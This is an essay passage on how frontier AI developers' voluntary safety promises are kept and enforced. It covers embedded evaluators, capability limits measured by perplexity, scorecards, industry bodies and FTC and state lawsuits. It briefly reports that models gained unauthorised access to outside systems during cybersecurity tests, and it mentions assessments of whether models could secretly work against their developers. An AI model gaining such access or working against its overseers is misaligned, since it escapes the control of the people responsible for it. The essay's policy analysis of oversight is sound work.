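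Some companies also kept burdensome promises. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute that gave direct access to their models to government staff, who might have found something embarrassing. They were also the only companies to show that they had tested their models for every kind of risk listed in the pledge. Both have publicly warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so they had a reputation to protect, and their employees may have insisted on the tests.

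Developers have a poorer record of keeping promises to hold back. According to Kahn, OpenAI never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to adequate safeguards. These promises were few, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run without having promised to do so. Even so, a government or rival should expect a frontier developer to be more willing to publish a framework than to follow it when following it means falling behind.

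### From pledges to law

Defenders of voluntary promises can accept this record and still make Wildeford's argument that a voluntary trial prepares the way for a law. Zhang and colleagues describe several laws that adopt safety frameworks in this way.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish and follow a framework, and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. In the European Union, a developer can sign a voluntary code that includes a framework and use it to show that it meets its binding obligations under the AI Act. A developer that does not sign must show compliance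 in some other way.

China may be at an earlier stage of the same path. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five more joined when the text was updated in July 2025. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make frameworks compulsory for frontier developers.

The history partly supports the defenders. Companies had been writing frameworks for two years before California required them, so legislators could see what a workable one looked like. But this doesn't prove that the pledges caused the laws. Legislators might have acted sooner if the companies had had no promises to point to. The 2023 signatories also said they would keep their promises only until regulations covered the same issues.

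The new laws also keep a weakness of the pledges. California requires developers to follow their frameworks but lets them write the frameworks themselves, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The White House Accord goes further than the law on outside audits, which California does not require. If legislators adopted the Accord's approach, they would have to specify what the auditor should test, who may do the audit and what happens to a company that fails, all of which the signatories left out.

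## How anyone can tell whether a promise is being kept

Hobbes expected people to argue about whether someone had kept an agreement even when they all meant to keep it. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he says they can disagree about whether someone did a thing, which is a question of fact, or whether it was against the rules, which is a question of right. He thinks the quarrel will continue unless both sides agree to accept the decision of a third person, an arbitrator. "No man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause", he writes, because everyone is presumed to act for his own benefit. Someone who stands to gain more if one side wins shouldn't arbitrate either. Hobbes says such a person has taken a bribe, even if he could not avoid it, and nobody has to trust him.

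For most promises, AI developers still report on their own compliance. For example, only OpenAI has the figures that would show whether it gave safety research the computing power it had promised.

If outsiders can't establish the facts, the other means of enforcement fail too, because customers, courts, investors and rivals can respond only to a breach they know about. Suppose a company gains 10 by breaking a promise and loses 30 if others find out. On average, it comes out ahead if the chance of discovery is below one in three. A penalty of 100 lowers that threshold to one in ten, but no penalty deters a company that is sure nobody will find out. Secrecy also hurts companies that keep their promises, because a developer that has paused can't prove it, which gives its rivals less reason to pause.

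### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026 would check whether a developer was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. He cited banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to the idea immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

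The companies then had to settle what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

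Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's employees may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

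Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. But Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the announcement, in Spanish, as saying that METR "is free to characterise" those cuts publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

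METR had worked under weaker terms before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, according to a METR statement that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore could not check all of METR's reasons for its conclusions.

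The review still put a second opinion on record five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Outside scrutiny may have contributed to that announcement.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Suppose the team reads a random 1% of a company's records. It has a 1% chance of finding a breach that appears in only one record, and about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding one that appears in 100. A small team is therefore much more likely to notice a safety practice neglected for months than a single improper decision. Evaluators who know where to look will do better than random sampling.

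### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The table uses the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) and *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
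| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff it can interview |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI said that assessors would get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data where an assessment needs them. But the projects are short pilots, and thezvi objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that he had asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over access that Altman had already promised.

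A more serious problem for anyone who relies on OpenAI's promises is that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, so all four could succeed without revealing a broken promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and as part of its work under the White House Accord. The Accord does not require embedded evaluators, so OpenAI may well have satisfied it, but the company has not yet done what Altman promised.

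Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumour, but also lets OpenAI block a true account that only its employees could give. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

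The companies reasonably want confidentiality, because an evaluator could take secrets to a rival or lose them to a thief. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. The Indian Express reports that the companies discussed having employees watch evaluators as they work. Such monitoring would make theft harder, but it would also discourage staff from speaking frankly. METR has asked for private interviews.

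METR takes no payment for risk assessments, and outside funders have committed about $71 million to it, so it could survive without fees from any one developer. But AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it also needs for its other research. After investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, acknowledged worrying that they might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. The Indian Express reports that this worry shaped their judgements in drafting, editing and redacting their report, although they stood by its findings.

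METR has nevertheless criticised a company it depends on. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, said Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, announced in September, was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The Indian Express mentions no fee, and whether Anthropic pays for the work is unconfirmed. Even without a fee, Accenture has an interest in Anthropic's success, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in it and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would fail Hobbes's stricter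 test because it gains if the evaluation favours Anthropic.

In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment that suggests how much these arrangements matter. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

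Bank examiners have the same advantage over AI evaluators, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. But they still miss things. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades that its roughly 65 resident federal examiners had failed to question in time, partly because the bank had left information out of its regular reports. Amodei now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, but if companies still choose the evaluators, they will have reason to avoid the most demanding ones.

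### Auditors, incident reports and employees

An external auditor usually visits at intervals and compares a company's records and controls with a standard. It can confirm that a safety team exists, or that the company ran a test when it said it did, but it can easily miss a failure in a part of the business it does not sample. Anthropic had filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but it did not run them on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor that checked only customers' chats could have approved the filters. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself in its August risk report.

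Incident reports depend on companies noticing what has gone wrong. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff gathering records for METR in August found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The company had been willing to disclose its failures, but it found the fourth case only because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

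Employees can see decisions that leave little record. Kahn relied on employees for his account of OpenAI's missing computing power. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn and publicly criticised the company's safety culture. That same week OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, all closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. Even if that is true, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

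General whistleblowing laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act specifically protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employees need only have reasonable cause to believe what they report.

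Since the Act requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, it covers someone who reports that a company has ignored its framework, but it may not cover someone who reports that the company has broken a promise its chief executive made in an essay. The Act also does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so an employee who takes a concern directly to METR may have less protection than one who takes it to a manager.

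### Measuring a shared limit on capability

A promise to stop at some level of capability also requires a way to measure capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that under the limits Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended this measure in an essay eight days earlier.

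A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate perplexity, testers run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and the perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a log-perplexity of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower score means better prediction.

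On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Developers would therefore have to agree on a limit without knowing which abilities lay beyond it. One practical advantage of the measure is that a developer can track the score during training and stop before finishing the model.

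Comparing companies is harder, as Pachocki acknowledges, because they use different training data and different tests. A model trained on more computer code will predict code better but may not be more capable in general. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, so that the negative logarithms add up to 19 for each. If one model divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, they score 0.95 and 0.76 per token, although neither predicts the passage better. Testers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but differences in training data have no such simple correction.

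InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its own internal code. If OpenAI published the test text, others could check the scores, but developers could also train on the text and improve their scores without improving much else. An independent body could keep a secret set of text and test every company's models on it. This body would need access to models still in training, which embedded evaluators could provide.

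Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and further training after the model had learned to predict text. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. OpenAI therefore proposes to use other evaluations as well, but each would need its own agreed test and someone to run it.

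Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stay within a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to current tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Even if every company accepted the same perplexity score, a company that wanted to go past the limit could still end up judging whether its own safeguards were good enough.

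## What a broken promise costs in reputation

People who read about a broken promise may be able to punish the company, even though the evaluator who discovered it usually can't. Engineers can refuse to work there, customers can buy from a rival, and officials can stop believing what the company tells them. A developer that expects this has a reason to keep its promises even where no law requires it to.

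### Fear and pride

Near the end of chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes relies on fear to make people keep their promises, because he thinks the only other motive, pride "in appearing not to need to break it", is too rare. People can fear unseen spirits, such as God, or the people they would wrong. Hobbes thinks God is more powerful but most people fear one another more. In the state of nature, however, nobody can tell who is stronger until they fight, so fear of other people is too weak to hold anyone to a promise. All two people can do there is make each other swear by the God each fears. Hobbes thinks the oath increases the fear but adds nothing to the obligation.

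Publicity does something similar for a company's promise. A chief executive who announces a safety commitment in an essay has no more legal duty to keep it than if he had written it in a memo, but many more people will know if he breaks it. They can't force the company to keep its promise and can only withhold something it wants from them, such as work, money or trust.

Pride may do more to make AI developers keep their promises than Hobbes expected. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and he clearly wants people to know it. But a company that cares about *appearing* not to need to break its word has little reason to keep a promise that nobody can check. Pride also comes more easily to a company that is ahead, because one that is losing customers may need to break its promise.

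### Who punishes a developer

Economists have used share prices to measure the cost of a bad reputation in other industries. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. The companies lost market value when the misstatements came to light, partly because of legal penalties and partly because false accounts had inflated their share prices. The three economists attributed the rest of the loss to damaged reputation, and estimated that this part was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

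In 2005, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found almost no reputational loss for companies that broke environmental laws. Those companies lost about as much in market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to damaged reputation.

The difference probably depends on who gets hurt. A company that falsifies its accounts cheats investors and suppliers, who then demand better terms or stay away. A polluter hurts its neighbours, who may never have bought anything from it. AI developers' safety promises protect both customers and outsiders. A business customer has its own reasons to care whether an AI agent might leak its files. It has much less reason to pay extra for a developer's precautions against an engineered pandemic, because it gets the same protection if other customers pay.

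Employees seem to react more to a broken promise than customers do. OpenAI lost safety researchers around the time it failed to provide the computing power it had promised them. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. Engineers may prefer a more careful employer, but Anthropic was also growing fast and offering shares that might soon be worth far more, and job records don't include people's reasons for moving.

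OpenAI's users did not visibly react to the missing computing power. In August 2024, three months after Kahn's report, the company said that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users, twice as many as the previous autumn. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but most users had probably never heard of the promise.

Users reacted quickly to a simpler story in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% the next day, and Anthropic's app went to the top of Apple's download chart. A one-day jump doesn't show how many people stayed away. OpenAI had also dropped its general ban on military uses two years earlier, with much less public notice, so people were responding to the news rather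 than to the change in policy.

In the same dispute, the government punished Anthropic for refusing to remove its limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic later challenged the government's response in court. A government can therefore fail to protect a developer's promises when it is also a customer and those promises restrict what it wants to do.

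Officials who wanted to favour careful suppliers would also need good information about them. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre has stopped publishing its research, so buyers outside the government can't use its findings either.

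### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei argues that reputation can spread responsible practices as well as punish companies. In what he calls the race to the top, a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts people who value it, which gives its rivals a reason to adopt it too.

His main example is recruitment. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it needs no central direction, and he calls its effects very strong.

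The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei gives no figures and doesn't say which practices spread this way or which companies copied them. He also has an interest in the conclusion, because he uses the race to the top to justify building a technology he considers dangerous.

thezvi raises a further problem. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic know that the company looks for people who fit its culture, so they may praise its safety practices to get hired. If they then repeat this reason to the companies they turned down, those companies will overestimate how much recruits care. thezvi thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but the influence would fade if rivals discovered that recruits had really chosen the better pay.

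Researchers could test the claim by asking recruits anonymously, some time after they started work, why they chose one company over another. They could then check whether the companies that lost the most recruits for lacking a practice adopted it sooner than others. They would also have to track practices that recruits never mentioned, because companies copy one another for many reasons.

OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators shows how fast one company can match another. Altman made the promise on the day Amodei published his proposal. That was much too soon for any recruit to have influenced him, so he was probably responding to public attention. But the agreements OpenAI later signed were narrower than his promise. A company matching a rival's practice only needs to copy the parts its audience can see, and few recruits will read an evaluator's contract.

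Companies may also copy one another in weakening their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards in response to rivals, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's decision caused Anthropic's, but it made Anthropic's less conspicuous.

### The AI Safety Index

A scorecard helps recruits, customers and journalists compare companies. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In 2023 the Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so companies can accuse it of bias.

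The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The Institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers until 3 June. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential. On its scale, a C is worth 2 points and an A 4.

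| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. The highest grade was D+, and six of the nine companies failed, as the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary shows.

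There is little sign that the grades changed how companies behave. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Fortune article on the December edition, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for receiving some of the worst grades possible. Seven months later, Meta had improved slightly and the other two had fallen to an F. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, but so had several other companies, and the Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached. Those deadlines explain the updates at least as well as embarrassment over the grades does.

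The Index also gives companies little reason to fear breaking any single promise. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise between the two editions, yet it kept its C+ and came first again, because the overall grade combines many indicators. The Institute reported the change separately, in a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with that finding, but anyone who looked only at the overall grades would have missed it. A scorecard meant to protect promises would list each one beside the company's record of keeping it and show which had been withdrawn.

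### Could the Frontier Model Forum expel a promise-breaker?

Hobbes thought that a group formed for mutual defence would throw out a man who broke his covenants. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing frontier developers have to such a group. Its four founders admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions are more demanding than the White House Accord's. According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and support outside safety research. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years and have a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", a condition it could meet without ever delaying a model.

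The Forum mostly produces advice and research. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as biological risks and outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its 2025 operating revenue as $3 million. A separate safety fund, which the founders and several philanthropists support, has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One grant went towards a 322-question test of whether models can help solve practical problems in virology laboratories.

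In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The list does not include broken safety promises, so a member could learn from the Forum that a rival's safeguards had a flaw, but not that the rival had skipped a test it promised to run.

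The Frontier Model Forum's published conditions cover admission and don't mention expulsion, though its bylaws may allow it. Expelling a member would be difficult in any case, because members' representatives make up the board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Four of the six members are the companies that the Future of Life Institute criticised for weakening their promises to pause, and expelling them all would leave only Amazon and Microsoft.

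Expulsion could also make the public less safe. A company that lost access to warnings about new attacks would still release models, and might protect them less well. The Forum could instead tell the other members about the broken promise, or suspend the company's vote but keep sending it warnings.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body that may have more power. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays an earlier report based on unnamed sources. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify auditors. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which no existing body does.

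The companies modeled the new authority on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can end a broker's career because federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it. Nothing would require an AI developer to join the new authority. Stan reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it when a draft executive order stalled, and that they have not yet said how the authority would enforce its standards. An expelled developer could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers required membership.

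### When a bad reputation costs little

The users who deleted ChatGPT's app could see what OpenAI had done, knew whom to blame and could switch to another app. People who want to punish a broken safety promise often lack at least one of these advantages. For example, outsiders didn't know about OpenAI's missing computing power until employees talked.

A developer that breaks a promise is likely to lose fewer customers if its rivals have broken it too. Suppose a tenth of each developer's customers would switch to a rival that had kept a promise their own supplier broke. A developer that broke the promise alone would lose a tenth of its customers, but it would lose none if all its rivals had also broken it, because those customers would have no better company to switch to. Four leading developers have now weakened their promises to pause, so a customer who objects to one of them would find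 much the same fault with the other three.

Mark Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to *AI Round-Up* (Fladgate, 2026), a law firm's summary of the news. He is probably right about failures that hurt a company's own customers, who can complain and leave. His argument is weaker for harm to everyone else, as the studies of polluters suggest. Even its own customers may not be a developer's worry if its models are much better than anyone else's. For example, a bank that has built its software around the leading model may dislike the developer's conduct and still renew the contract.

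The best researchers may also stay with the leader, because it has the most interesting models to work on. Amodei says that the race to the top works best when the most responsible company is ahead, because it can then do more to raise the others' standards. But if that company breaks its word, its staff and customers have less reason to leave than a weaker rival's would.

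## How law can hold a developer to its own words

A developer that keeps its customers and staff after breaking a promise may still be held liable in court. But American courts don't enforce a promise just because someone made it. Anyone who sues has to show that the promise misled people, that it was part of a bargain, or that a statute required the developer to keep it.

### When a broken pledge is deceptive

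Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already enforce it against AI companies without a new law from Congress. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

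A pledge can count as such a claim even if it never appears in an advertisement. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the first White House pledge, argues that the FTC can act on promises in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum. It cites cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC also judges the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary person, so careful wording doesn't always protect a company.

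The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company from repeating the deception. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 because it was already under an order when it misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier order on privacy. An AI developer's first broken promise could therefore cost it little, but the resulting order would expose it to fines for the next one.

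Many safety promises would fail the materiality test. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals probably did not choose it because OpenAI had promised computing power for research on superhuman AI. The researchers who joined OpenAI might have a better case, since the FTC has also protected recruits. In 2017, Uber paid $20 million to settle FTC charges that it had attracted drivers with exaggerated claims about their earnings.

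A promise must also be specific enough to be proved false. According to the legal commentary, much of the 2023 pledge is vague, but the FTC could enforce the promises to test models for listed risks and to report the models' capabilities and limits. The FTC could enforce almost nothing in the White House Accord's opening statement of belief. It could easily pursue a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor.

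A developer can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its unconditional commitment to adequate safeguards, so people who became customers afterwards could hardly say that the old text had misled them. Earlier customers may have more protection. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and rented out data collected under the old one. By analogy, a developer that sold year-long subscriptions by promising a safeguard might have to keep it for those subscribers, though no court has decided this.

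Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, so enforcing it depends on whether the agency's leaders want to act. A rival can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act if it lost business because of the false claim. The Cato Institute, which likes the idea of the FTC enforcing the Accord, complains that nobody has said what sanctions a company would face or what would make its controls adequate. It worries that officials could use this lack of detail to punish companies they dislike.

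### The investigations of 2026

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. According to one unnamed person cited in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

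The FTC also asked for marketing materials, which suggests it is considering a deception case, in which it would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Curi's source said the FTC planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. AI Central reports that METR is among them. Investigators could then see evidence that METR's agreements prevent it from publishing, but developers may tell evaluators less if they expect the government to read what they share. No public charges appear to have followed so far.

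States have similar consumer protection laws, and California has gone further than the FTC. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court agrees, it will punish OpenAI for breaking safety assurances that no statute required it to give.

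OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI company had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, a more familiar kind of consumer case.

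Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Ten misleading statements would cost a defendant at most $25,000 if each counted once, but if the court counted each misled user, a million users could cost it $2.5 billion. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

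### What would turn a pledge into a contract

An American contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange for the other's promise. Most safety pledges are closer to what Hobbes called gifts. The government promised the signatories of the 2023 pledge nothing in return, so it could not have sued them for breach of contract. Members of the public have an even weaker claim, because courts rarely let outsiders enforce an agreement unless the parties meant to give them that right.

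Courts may enforce a promise even without an exchange if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, they did, and it would be unjust to leave them with the loss. This rule, called promissory estoppel, resembles Hobbes's view that someone who offers a prize for a race owes it to the winner. A researcher who turned down another job because OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power might have sued under this rule. But he would have had to prove what he lost, and a court would more likely have awarded him lost pay than ordered OpenAI to provide the computing power.

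Even a donor can find a developer's promises hard to enforce. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. His claims had failed by June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

The drafter of an agreement can supply the missing exchange. A bank that buys an AI service could insist on a clause requiring the developer to follow its own safety framework and to give a refund if it does not. A government could do the same when it buys models. It could also ask for promises in return for an approval the company needs, as California attorney general Rob Bonta did in 2025 when he cleared OpenAI's plan to restructure. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says he signed a binding agreement requiring OpenAI to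 have an internal committee review each model's safety and security.

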